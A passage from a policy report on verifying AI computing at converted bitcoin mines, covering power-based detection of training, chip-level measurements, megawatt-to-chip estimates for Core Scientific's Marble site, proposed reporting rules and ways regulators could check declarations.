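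Partial smoothing may reduce detection only slightly. In the simulation, equipment that removed half of the power swing near the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 percent or more near the middle of the usual frequency range cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. A meter on the computers' side of the battery would restore the signal, as would a meter on the battery itself, because its charging and discharging follow the same cycle. Either would require access to the site, which an outsider with the utility's readings does not have.

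Sites differ in how much energy storage they have. According to the NERC white paper attached to Eubanks's testimony, AI training sites commonly leave out uninterruptible power supplies for their computers and rely on checkpoints instead. Huang and colleagues describe a different arrangement as usual. If the white paper is right, some training sites may smooth their load less than their size would suggest, though new rules for large customers could change that.

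### Measurements on single chips

Probes inside the building can take much more detailed measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip.

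Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for AI models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip uses less power during the *optimizer update*, the part of each step when the computer adjusts the model's parameters. During the update, the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, but that rate is thousands of times higher than the meter's in the facility simulation.

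Most of the 25 non-AI activities were basic operations such as multiplying matrices, sorting numbers and copying memory, and none was hashing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can recognize cryptocurrency mining on a GPU, and it doesn't cover bitcoin ASICs. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the step-by-step generation of answers, which makes up much of a chatbot's work.

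Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to distinguish AI training from other GPU work. They read nine measurements a second from sensors and counters built into the GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The non-AI work included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, along with scientific calculations and video rendering.

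One reading a second was too slow in the facility simulation but enough in this test, because the chip supplies eight measurements besides power, none of which are available to a utility. The test also grouped mining with inference and all other non-training work, so the 98.2 percent does not measure how well the method identifies mining. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used counters built into the processor to try to identify covert cryptocurrency mining.

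Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was consistently more than 90 percent accurate when they trained it on one type of data center GPU and tested it on another, but accuracy often fell below 50 percent when one of the two was a consumer GPU. The operator also controls the software that sends the readings, so an outside verifier would need some protection against false reports. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem with an external probe, but somebody has to enter the building to attach it.

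Anyone allowed to attach a probe to a GPU at a former bitcoin mine already knows that the machine isn't a mining ASIC. Chip-level measurements would be more useful for telling training from inference, or for detecting mining on GPUs. In these experiments and in the facility simulation, operators can lower detection rates by disguising the work, though this often makes it slower or less efficient.

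A newer experiment, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), starts from what the operator says the hardware is doing. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it processed prompts, generated text and sat idle, then used software to flag anything that differed from these recordings. Without needing examples of training, the software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. In a separate continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

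The check depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the software raised an alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would soon notice that mistake. Corrupt reference recordings are more dangerous because they can make the software fail to detect training without raising an alarm.

The test used a small AI model on one chip, and the method would be hard to extend to a large site. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier would need a much lower false-alarm rate, or would have to monitor a small sample of chips and investigate only alarms that persisted.

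## Why megawatts do not give the amount of AI computing

Outsiders who cannot measure the chips themselves usually have only a number of megawatts, from a connection agreement, a company announcement or a meter. They may try to work out from it how many AI chips a site holds. That inference has four premises:

1. A large AI cluster needs a large power supply.
2. Large power supplies leave records.
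3. The megawatts on record serve AI.
4. Megawatts convert to chips at a known rate.

### Which premises hold at a converted site

Large AI clusters clearly need a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 *H100-equivalents* need about 10 MW. An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing speed, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 100 MW, far more than an ordinary office building gets. A cluster of 100 would need only about 100 kilowatts, so looking for large power supplies does not help find small clusters.

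Large grid supplies also leave records, which can outlast the machines. Core Scientific's site at Marble, North Carolina, is a former bitcoin mine that now houses CoreWeave's GPUs. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), filed in March, still lists an industrial power contract from December 2017 and an interruptible supply agreement from August 2018, both with a local utility, Murphy Electric Power Board. The list doesn't name Marble, but Core Scientific reports only one site in North Carolina, so the contracts probably cover it. A 2018 amendment names MineCo Holdings, as Core Scientific was then called, as the company taking over the 2017 contract. Law Insider, a contract database, has a copy. An analyst could have found a large electricity customer in these papers, but no sign that its site would later house AI chips.

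While a site is being converted, not all of its recorded megawatts go to AI. Core Scientific's accounts give a rough idea of how it divided its power between mining and AI. In the last quarter of 2025, its power costs for colocation and mining were $37.6 million. Colocation, which is mostly AI, accounted for $6.2 million, or about 17 percent. The same calculation for 2024 as a whole gives about 3 percent. These are shares of spending rather than energy, and electricity prices differ between sites, but crediting all of the company's power to AI would have greatly overstated AI's share.

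A site's megawatts are only a partial guide to how many chips it has. Engineers know roughly how much power each generation of chip needs, but outsiders often don't know which generation a site has or whether its racks are full.

### The formula, worked for Marble

The inference can be written as a formula:

**Number of accelerators = approved capacity × share in use for AI ÷ (PUE × IT power per accelerator)**

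The share of the supply used for AI includes the power for cooling the AI halls. The IT power per accelerator covers the chip and a portion of the power for the processors, switches and storage around it. The result is the number of accelerators the supply can support.

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) provides most of the inputs for Marble. In June 2024, Core Scientific announced that about 70 of the site's 100 MW would power CoreWeave's computers. By March 2026, it had delivered two of three halls, with 37 MW of billable power supporting about 15,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. By May, it had handed over the whole site, about 65 MW.

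CoreWeave rents 37 MW for 15,000 GPUs, or about 2.47 kilowatts per GPU. The measured draw may be lower.

The planned 70 MW from 100 MW implies a ratio of 1.43. Core Scientific's Muskogee site has the same ratio, since Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Core Scientific and Port Muskogee Break Ground* describes a 100 MW data center with about 70 MW for the computers and 30 MW for supporting systems. The ratio can stand in for PUE, although a site's annual average PUE is probably lower because the connection has to cover the hottest hours.

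If the whole site serves AI, the formula gives 100 MW × 1 ÷ (1.43 × 0.00247 MW), or about 28,000 GPUs. Using the 65 MW that Core Scientific delivered gives about 26,000 GPUs.

The figure of 28,000 GPUs would have been wrong at earlier dates. Marble had roughly the same grid capacity in June 2024, when it was a Bitcoin mine and had none of these GPUs. In March 2026 it had about 15,000, so the share in use for AI was about 53 percent. Neither figure can be worked out from the approved capacity.

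Even that capacity is uncertain. The local newspaper Cherokee Scout reports 104 MW, while *Marble, North Carolina*, a page on Core Scientific's website, lists 117 MW. The company may have enlarged the supply, or the figures may measure slightly different things. At 117 MW, the formula gives about 33,000 GPUs.

The newspaper also calculated that Marble's 104 MW would meet about 38 percent of CoreWeave's contract, which was then about 270 MW. But the 104 MW is the site's total capacity, and the contract presumably counts IT power. With 70 MW of IT power, Marble's share would be about 26 percent.

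Epoch AI estimates that the finished site has 79,000 H100-equivalents. Its March estimate was 43,000 for about 15,000 GPUs, or roughly 2.9 per GPU. At that rate, 26,000 GPUs would be about 75,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 percent below Epoch's estimate for the finished site. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch's March and May estimates both work out at about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch also converted megawatts into chips.

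### How the type of chip changes the answer

If CoreWeave had filled Marble with H100s, at Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1 kilowatt each, the same 65 MW would have supported about 65,000 of them. The roughly 26,000 newer GPUs have slightly more computing speed in total. An analyst who wrongly assumed H100s could overstate the number of chips by a factor of 2.5 while slightly understating the computing speed.

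Nvidia's next generation uses still more power per chip. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, not counting equipment outside the rack. Marble's 65 MW would support at most 20,000 to 25,000 of these GPUs.

Epoch's estimates for other Core Scientific sites show how much the conversion rate varies. The table divides Epoch's figures for computing speed by its figures for IT power.

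| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chip, as estimated by Epoch | H100-equivalents per MW (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 262 MW | 253,000 | – | 970 |
| Dalton 1 and 2, Georgia | 28 MW | 32,000 | B300 | 1,140 |
| Marble, North Carolina | 65 MW | 79,000 | B200 | 1,220 |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma (projected) | 153 MW | 198,000 | B300 | 1,290 |

The figures for Dalton and Muskogee come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) and *CoreWeave Muskogee OK* (2026), respectively. The two sites differ by about 13 percent even though Epoch expects the same chip at both. Some of that difference may come from the power figures. MarketBeat reports that Core Scientific had 30 MW in service at the first phase of Dalton, while Epoch's figure is 28 MW.

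At the end of September, Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW across the company. At the lowest and highest rates in the table, that would be about 470,000 and 630,000 H100-equivalents, assuming CoreWeave has filled every hall it pays for.

Denton suggests that power can arrive well before the chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 67 MW of IT power and 65,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Two weeks later, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) relayed a report, based on internal company messages, that CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs online there. At Marble's rate of GPUs per megawatt, 67 MW could support about 27,000. If Denton has the same kind of GPU as Marble, 16,000 of them would be about 46,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate based on power would be about 40 percent too high. The error would be smaller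 if the number online was well above 16,000.

### The same 100 MW as a mine or a cloud

Whether a site has any AI chips matters much more than which type it has. Suppose a 100 MW mine has a PUE of 1.05, which leaves about 95 MW for its machines. Miners measure efficiency in joules per terahash, the energy needed to compute a trillion hashes. At 30 joules per terahash, the efficiency of the better machine in the break-even example based on Majumder's hashprice, the mine would compute about 3.2 million terahashes a second. At 60 joules per terahash it would compute half as many, and neither figure can be converted into H100-equivalents.

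A conventional cloud data center with a PUE of 1.25 would have 80 MW for its computers, enough for about 8,000 to 11,000 traditional racks at 7 to 10 kW each. Clouds often include some accelerators, and if AI servers used 5 percent of that power, the site would have about 1,600 GPUs of the kind at Marble.

| What the 100 MW supplies | IT power in use | AI accelerators (calculated, except March 2026) |
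|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 95 MW | 0 |
| Conventional cloud | 80 MW | 0, or about 1,600 if AI takes 5% |
| Marble, March 2026 | 37 MW | About 15,000 |
| Marble, fully handed over | 65 MW | About 26,000 |
| Marble, if it held H100s | 65 MW | About 65,000 |

The mine has the most IT power in the table but no AI accelerators, so ranking sites by IT power alone would put it first.

### Other large users of electricity

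If the account isn't labeled, many more kinds of users could be drawing the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether inspectors could find hidden AI sites by searching utility records for a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't have that pattern, but Bitcoin mines do, as do telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories that run around the clock.

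Inspectors looking for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would search for loads of about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size. The estimate is probably too low because it misses some companies' own data centers and many in China. Inspectors would also have to check cryptocurrency mines, such as the 137 on the EIA's list, as well as metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load cannot identify an AI site.

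Smaller clusters are even harder to pick out. A 1 MW cluster could be mistaken for a hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide and millions of other American businesses have similar loads.

Even at 100 MW, AI computing would not make a former mine stand out if it drew as much power as the mining did, because the utility already expects a large, steady load there.

### Energy and the number of operations

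Even a correct chip count shows only how much computing a site could do. Some proposed AI rules depend on how many operations a training run performs. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates Marble's peak speed at 1.56 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in an 8-bit number format. At that speed, the site would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week, although actual training is slower.

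Every operation uses energy, so an inspector might hope to work out the number of operations from a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far this works if the operator may be doing more than it declares. The same three researchers had simulated the detection of training from power patterns. Here they asked only how much computing took place, using this relationship:

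**Power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead**

The same energy total can correspond to very different amounts of computing because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Within one common 16-bit format, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because of the values in the calculation. The chip's overhead also varied, from about 60 to 101 watts after allowing for meter error.

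The researchers calculated the most additional computation consistent with the meter reading. They divided the uncertain energy by the lowest energy per operation they found, 0.51 picojoules, and checked that the chip had enough spare time for the extra work. They expressed the result as a fraction of the machine's capacity in the declared number format.

The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy that work uses contributes 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90, and uncertainty about overhead adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. Including the declared 0.42, the true total could be as high as 1.58. These figures can exceed 1 because the chip performs some other kinds of operation twice as fast as the declared kind.

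The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that perhaps no real program can reach. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of two runs whose computation differed by 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Under their assumptions, the worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

An inspector who knows more than the energy total can lower the limit. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

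| Condition | Computation the meter cannot exclude, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The meter is accurate, and the declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector repeats the declared work to measure its energy, and can observe the chip's clock speed and how the work uses memory | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the cheaper of two tested language-model components | 0.071 |
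| The chip was active throughout the period, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on observing the clock speed, and the researchers know of no way for an inspector to do that today. Without that observation, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. The 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's hardware uses almost the same energy as the operator's. If the difference were larger, as it might be between different makers' chips, the limit would be about 0.54.

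The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what the operator would want to run, which an inspector cannot confirm with a power meter. The 0.059 therefore applies to a favorable case, and an inspector using present methods would get a result much closer to those at the top of the table.

None of these limits applies directly to a converted mine. The researchers tested one model of GPU, using an energy counter inside the chip. A meter outside the chip would also record cooling and electrical losses, which would add uncertainty. The researchers offer no limit for a building with thousands of chips. Even if the 0.059 limit applied to a site of Marble's size, the equivalent of about 4,700 H100s would be unaccounted for.

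### What power records are still good for

Power records are more useful for ruling out amounts of computing that a site could not run. With a 117 MW connection, no losses and the most computing per megawatt in Epoch's estimates, Marble could run about 150,000 H100-equivalents, so a million would be impossible on that supply with current chips. This limit rises as chips become more efficient, and it no longer holds if the owner adds generators that the record leaves out.

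An inspector could use the same calculation to decide which sites to check first. At Epoch's highest rate, a single cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 77 MW of IT power. A 10 MW mine could power at most about 13,000, so an inspector looking for the larger cluster could leave the mine until last. This wouldn't work for a cluster spread over many small sites.

Meter readings can further lower the estimated maximum amount of AI computing at a site. If a site approved for 100 MW drew an average of 20 MW last month, it could not have kept 65 MW of AI servers busy, whatever its owner had installed. The grid company may already have that reading, and checking it doesn't require access to the building.

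Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using power records to complement satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. At a converted mine, the images can also fill gaps in the power record. Large chillers suggest that a hall no longer holds fan-cooled ASICs, and their number helps indicate how much heat the new machines produce. At Marble, images from April 17, 2026 showed the main hall and an outdoor equipment yard nearly complete, less than three weeks before Core Scientific announced the full handover. Epoch kept its estimate at 36 MW until that announcement, because images of a finished building don't show how much of it is in use.

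## What a declaration would have to state and how it could be checked

The companies at a converted site already know most of what outsiders try to infer from power records. The building's owner knows how much power reaches each hall, the chips' owner knows how many it has installed, and whoever runs jobs on them knows whether those jobs are training a model. A regulator could require each company to declare its part of this information.

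Companies could report their equipment once and update the entry when they replace machines. Their use of accelerators changes too quickly for that, so they would need to report it regularly, with each report covering a past period. The US government proposed a rule in 2024 that would have collected some of this information.

### The 2024 US proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report their largest AI training runs and computing clusters. The rule would have carried out an executive order that required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster (Federal Register, 2024).

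A cluster counted as large if a network faster than 300 gigabits per second connected its machines, directly or through one another, and their combined theoretical top speed for AI training exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

The converted mine at Marble, North Carolina, might have passed the second test, depending on the number format used to measure its speed. Epoch AI estimates its top speed at 1.56 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in an 8-bit format. Nvidia's AI chips generally run 16-bit operations at half their 8-bit speed, which would put Marble at 0.78 × 10<sup>20</sup>, below the threshold. The proposal didn't specify a format, so CoreWeave could have argued that it had nothing to report. A declaration that gives the model and number of chips avoids this problem, because a regulator can then work out the speed in any format.

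Each quarter, companies would have notified BIS of clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, among other activities. BIS would then have sent questions, which the companies would have had to answer within 30 days. The topics BIS listed mainly concern AI models, such as who holds a model's parameters and how the company tested it for dangerous capabilities. BIS could have added questions about clusters, but the proposal doesn't list any.

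At Marble, CoreWeave, which owns the chips, would probably have had to report. The utility's customer is Core Scientific, so the declaration and the utility's records would have been under different company names.

The rule apparently never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as unfinished in November 2024. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the executive order behind it as "now-repealed". But BIS also relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their premises. A later administration could use that law again.

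Companies objected to the reporting burden. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly. Much of that work would have been answering questions about model safety and cybersecurity, so a form about a site's machines should take much less time. The EIA expects its planned data center survey to take each respondent almost nine hours a year, though it may not cover the use of accelerators.

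### Bills and registries proposed since 2024

In 2026 members of Congress introduced several bills on data center reporting, most of them about electricity and water. Senator Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 MW to report each year on their monthly energy use, PUE and any on-site generation, and to forecast their energy use for five years. The bill has no field for machine type, although states could add one. A mine that converted without changing its electricity use could report nearly the same monthly figures before and after, if it counted as a data center at all.

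Senator Warner proposed a broader bill in July, also with a 25 MW threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the government would publish the reports every year, and the bill would void confidentiality clauses that prevented this.

Warner's bill also defines an AI data center, but only for tax purposes. The site must have at least one GPU, and at least 20 percent of it must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". King & Spalding notes that the bill gives no method for calculating the 20 percent. If the AI halls at a mixed site take up 15 percent of the floor area and 40 percent of the IT power, the site would qualify by power but not by floor area. A calculation based on hours of use could give a third percentage.

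A companion bill from Warner would create a public registry of the most advanced AI models, but not of the sites where they run. In July, King & Spalding thought Congress was unlikely to pass either bill in its current form before the session ended.

House members have proposed a survey of data centers' resource use, according to AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026). FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026) lists another House bill, which would make developers of "AI-focused data centers" disclose information before they build. These disclosures would describe plans, so someone would have to update them once the machines arrived.

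Other proposals would register chips instead of sites. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to create a registry of large groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how companies use their computing.

These proposals would cover clusters of very different sizes. One of the eight would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s. BIS's threshold was about 51,000 H100-equivalents, if companies counted 8-bit operations as Epoch AI does.

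### The fields

A reasonable threshold for converted mines would be 1 MW of IT power, the same as in the EIA's planned survey. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate, that would power about 1,000 H100s. The threshold should apply to all computing, including mining, so that a mine is already on file when its owner converts it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, and the use fields could build on that. In the table, "new" marks a field with no equivalent in the registers, surveys, rules or proposals described so far.

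| Field | Question it settles | Precedent | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Connection* | | | |
| Meter and connection identifiers | Which utility records belong to the site? | Texas mining register, for the meter | Utility's customer file |
| Approved capacity, on-site generation and batteries | How much power could the site use in all? | ERCOT's survey | Connection agreement, air permits |
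| *Equipment* | | | |
| IT power installed for mining, conventional cloud and AI | How much of the site is for AI? | New as a split by equipment | Satellite images of cooling, inspection |
| Models and counts of accelerators and mining machines | How much computing could the site do? | Chip registry sought by Chaudhry, for accelerators | Chip sales records, inspection |
| Largest cluster and links to other sites | Could the accelerators work on one job? | Federal Register proposal, for the cluster | Network equipment sales, inspection |
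| Site operator, chip owner and main user | Who can answer for each part? | Texas mining register, for the operator | Company filings, leases |
| *Use* | | | |
| Energy used for mining | Are the mining machines running? | New | Mining pool's records |
| Accelerator-hours for training, inference, other work, idle time and unknown use | What did the accelerators do? | Scher and Thiergart | Repeating samples of the work |

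For a mixed site, the most important addition is the split of IT power between mining and AI, because the Texas mining register could list the site simply as a mine even if most of its power went to AI.

The split should include only machines that the owner has installed and connected to power, because leased or billed megawatts could include empty racks. It should also classify machines by what they can do, so a GPU that renders films would count as an AI accelerator because its owner could use it for AI the next day. The use fields would record the rendering as "other work".

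The cluster field matters because 26,000 linked GPUs can train a much larger model than 26 separate groups of 1,000. Links to other sites matter too, since Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow outside connection, which could carry a chatbot's questions and answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. An operator with such a network could use it as evidence that the site runs only inference, because an inspector can check equipment more easily than past use.

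The last field is measured in accelerator-hours. One accelerator available for one hour counts as one, so 26,000 GPUs provide about 18.7 million in a 30-day month. The declaration has to include idle and unknown hours for the total to add up. Training should include any process in which a model learns from data, as it did in the BIS proposal. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may generate a lot of text so that the developer can use the results to adjust the model. The hours spent generating that text should count as training even though the chips are running inference.

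If the hours add up, a regulator can estimate how large a hidden training run could be, which Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. Suppose an operator at Marble could prove what its GPUs did for 90 percent of the hours in a month, leaving about 1.9 million GPU-hours unexplained. If the GPUs reached 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 11.6 million GPU-hours. Hiding that run would take more than six months of unexplained hours, and a regulator that looked at one month at a time would miss it.

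Companies may object that these answers would help their competitors. Chip counts show how fast a company is expanding, and a jump in training hours could reveal a new model. The BIS proposal would have kept all answers confidential, while Durbin's bill would publish only totals. A declaration could make public the connection fields (except the meter number) and the split of IT power, and reserve chip counts and hours for the regulator. The public part would add little to what companies such as Core Scientific already tell investors, but it would also cover private companies.

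### When companies would update the entry

The Texas mining register gives operators 30 days to report changes. The same deadline could apply to the connection and equipment fields whenever one of these things happens:

- The IT power of any class of machine, or any model of accelerator, has changed by at least 5 percent of the site's total since the last entry.
- The approved capacity, on-site generation or battery storage changes.
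- The largest cluster grows by 10 percent or more, or the owner adds a faster link to another site.
- A different company becomes the site operator, chip owner or main user.
- All the machines of one class have been off for 30 days.

The percentages are only starting points. Companies would also report their monthly use every quarter and confirm once a year that the equipment entry was still correct. The yearly confirmation would avoid the ambiguity that a lapsed entry creates in the Texas register.

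Changes should be measured from the last entry because a site can run both mining machines and accelerators, so its owner can convert it gradually. Suppose the owner of a site with 95 MW of mining machines replaced 4 MW of them with accelerators each month. If changes were measured monthly, none would reach the 5 percent threshold of 4.75 MW, and the owner could convert the whole site without reporting anything. Measured from the last entry, the change would reach 8 MW in the second month, and the owner would have to report it.

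The last of the five triggers covers idle sites. Hyperscale Data had turned off every mining machine at its Michigan site by September 1, 2026, but expected no AI capacity until December. If the machines were still in the building, the equipment entry would correctly list them as installed. After 30 days without mining, the company would have another 30 days to report that the site was idle, so the update would be due by October 31. Outsiders would then know not to count the site as either a working mine or an AI data center.

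A host such as Core Scientific often can't see what its tenant's machines are doing, and the tenant may not want it to. Each company could therefore file its own part under a shared site number. Core Scientific would report the connection and the power supplied to each hall, CoreWeave would report the chips and network, and the main user would report the hours. The regulator could combine these reports without sharing them among the companies. It would need only totals, which would protect the tenant's models and data and its customers' privacy.

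A cloud company that rents to hundreds of customers may not know what they use the accelerators for. It should be allowed to answer "unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess or pry into its customers' work. If one customer rented a large share of the accelerators, the regulator could ask that customer directly.

If a cluster moves from training to inference overnight, its equipment entry stays the same. Suppose all 26,000 GPUs at Marble switched halfway through a 30-day month. The quarterly report would show about 9.4 million accelerator-hours of training and the same amount of inference for that month. The label "training cluster" would have been wrong for half the month. Reporting each switch as it happened would be impractical, because an operator might make several in a day.

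A quarterly report could arrive more than three months after the work it describes, which is soon enough for statistics but too late to stop a prohibited training run. To stop one, a regulator would need continuous monitoring, such as the sensors on power cables that researchers have tested on single chips.

### A specimen for Marble

The table fills in the declaration for Marble as of May 2026, when Core Scientific handed over the whole site. Most values come from Epoch AI, which compiles its entry from satellite images and company disclosures. "Not public" means neither Epoch AI nor the company and press sources quoted earlier give a value.

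| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and connection identifiers | – | Not public |
| Approved capacity | 100, 104 or 117 MW | Public, but sources disagree |
| On-site generation and batteries | – | Not public |
| IT power for mining | 0 MW | Inferred from the handover |
| IT power for conventional cloud | Probably 0 MW | Inferred from the handover |
| IT power for AI | About 65 MW | Public, if CoreWeave has filled the halls |
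| Accelerator model | Nvidia B200 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Number of accelerators | About 26,000 | Calculated from the March figures |
| Largest cluster and links to other sites | – | Not public |
| Site operator | Core Scientific | Public |
| Chip owner | CoreWeave | Public |
| Main user | OpenAI | Speculative, according to Epoch AI |
| Energy used for mining | None | Inferred from the handover |
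| Accelerator-hours by use | – | Not public |

Marble is one of the better-documented conversions because both companies report to investors. Even so, the table lacks the accelerator-hours and the network details needed to tell whether all the GPUs could work on one training run, and the name of the main user is a guess. A table for a private company's site could have far more blanks.

The companies could fill in most of these blanks easily. Core Scientific has the meter numbers on its electricity bills, and CoreWeave had to plan the network before installing it. The hours would be harder to report, especially if the main user rents some of the machines to others.

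### Checking equipment

The Swedish tax audits suggest that some operators will give false answers if they gain from it. According to King & Spalding, Warner's bill would allow fines of up to $100,000 a day for a knowing failure to report or a materially misleading report. A full year of maximum fines would come to $36.5 million, about 1.5 percent of the $2.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates Marble cost. A company with a strong reason to hide a site might accept that risk, so the regulator would also have to check the answers.

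Company filings are an easy place to start checking a declaration. Epoch's $2.5 billion works out to about $38 million per megawatt, more than three times what Core Scientific expects to spend on AMD's buildings. The difference is presumably mostly chips and other computing equipment. A listed company that declared 26,000 GPUs should have spending or leases on a similar scale in its accounts. But accounts usually combine many sites, so they are better for checking a company's total than for checking Marble alone.

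Satellite images can be used to check whether a site declared as a mine has acquired the cooling equipment of an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW AI site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

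In one test, image-analysis software correctly identified every data center above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. Even at larger sites, images may not reveal a conversion like IREN's at Prince George, where the new GPUs use air cooling. A change in cooling equipment is therefore good evidence of conversion, but the lack of a change is weak evidence that a site is still a mine.

A regulator could check the declared number of accelerators by adding up a company's declarations for all its sites and comparing the total with the number manufacturers had sold it. If the declarations fell 50,000 chips short, the regulator would know that some were missing but not which sites they were at. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites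 and identified the buildings for about 15 percent.

An inspection can establish how many chips a particular site has. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave, which wouldn't require new technology. An inspector wouldn't have to open every rack. If Marble's GPUs are in racks of 72, the site has about 360 racks. If a tenth of those differed from the declaration, an inspector who opened 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if fewer racks differed.

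### Checking claimed mining

Mining leaves a record that other computing doesn't. Miners commonly join a *pool*, a group that shares its income according to how much hashing each member does. Members send the pool their near misses, hashes that would have won if the threshold had been easier. Near misses turn up at a predictable average rate, so the pool can use them to estimate each member's hash rate. With 10,000 near misses, the estimate is typically within about 1 percent of the true rate.

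A regulator could ask for the pool's statement and convert the hash rate into power:

**Mining power = credited hash rate × energy per hash**

In this invented example, a partly converted site declares that its mining machines used an average of 60 MW last month and need 30 joules per terahash. Its mining pool credited it with an average of 1.5 million terahashes a second. At 30 joules each, those terahashes would require 45 million joules a second, or 45 MW, which leaves 15 MW of the declared power unexplained.

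The operator might have an innocent explanation. It may have sent some of its hashes to a second pool, or the machines may be older than it thought. At 40 joules per terahash, the machines would have used the full 60 MW. But 15 MW could also power about 6,000 GPUs of the kind at Marble, so the regulator would have good reason to send an inspector.

A perfect match can be misleading too. An operator could declare machines that need 30 joules per terahash but install newer ones that need 15. It would get the same hash rate from half the power, and could use the other 22.5 MW for AI. The regulator therefore needs to confirm the model of the mining machines.

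A company with several mines could also credit one site's hashes to another, because the pool records hashes by account, not by site. The regulator could reduce this problem by comparing the company's total hash rate with the declarations for all its mines. An operator could still buy hashes from another company, and the bitcoin earned from those hashes would cover much of the cost.

### Checking the use of accelerators

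AI work has no equivalent of a mining pool's statement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that the operator did no other work.

For the first part, Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work on other computers and comparing the results. If an operator declared a month of training, the verifier might rerun a few short stretches of it. The operator would have to hand over its model and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The rerun would therefore have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

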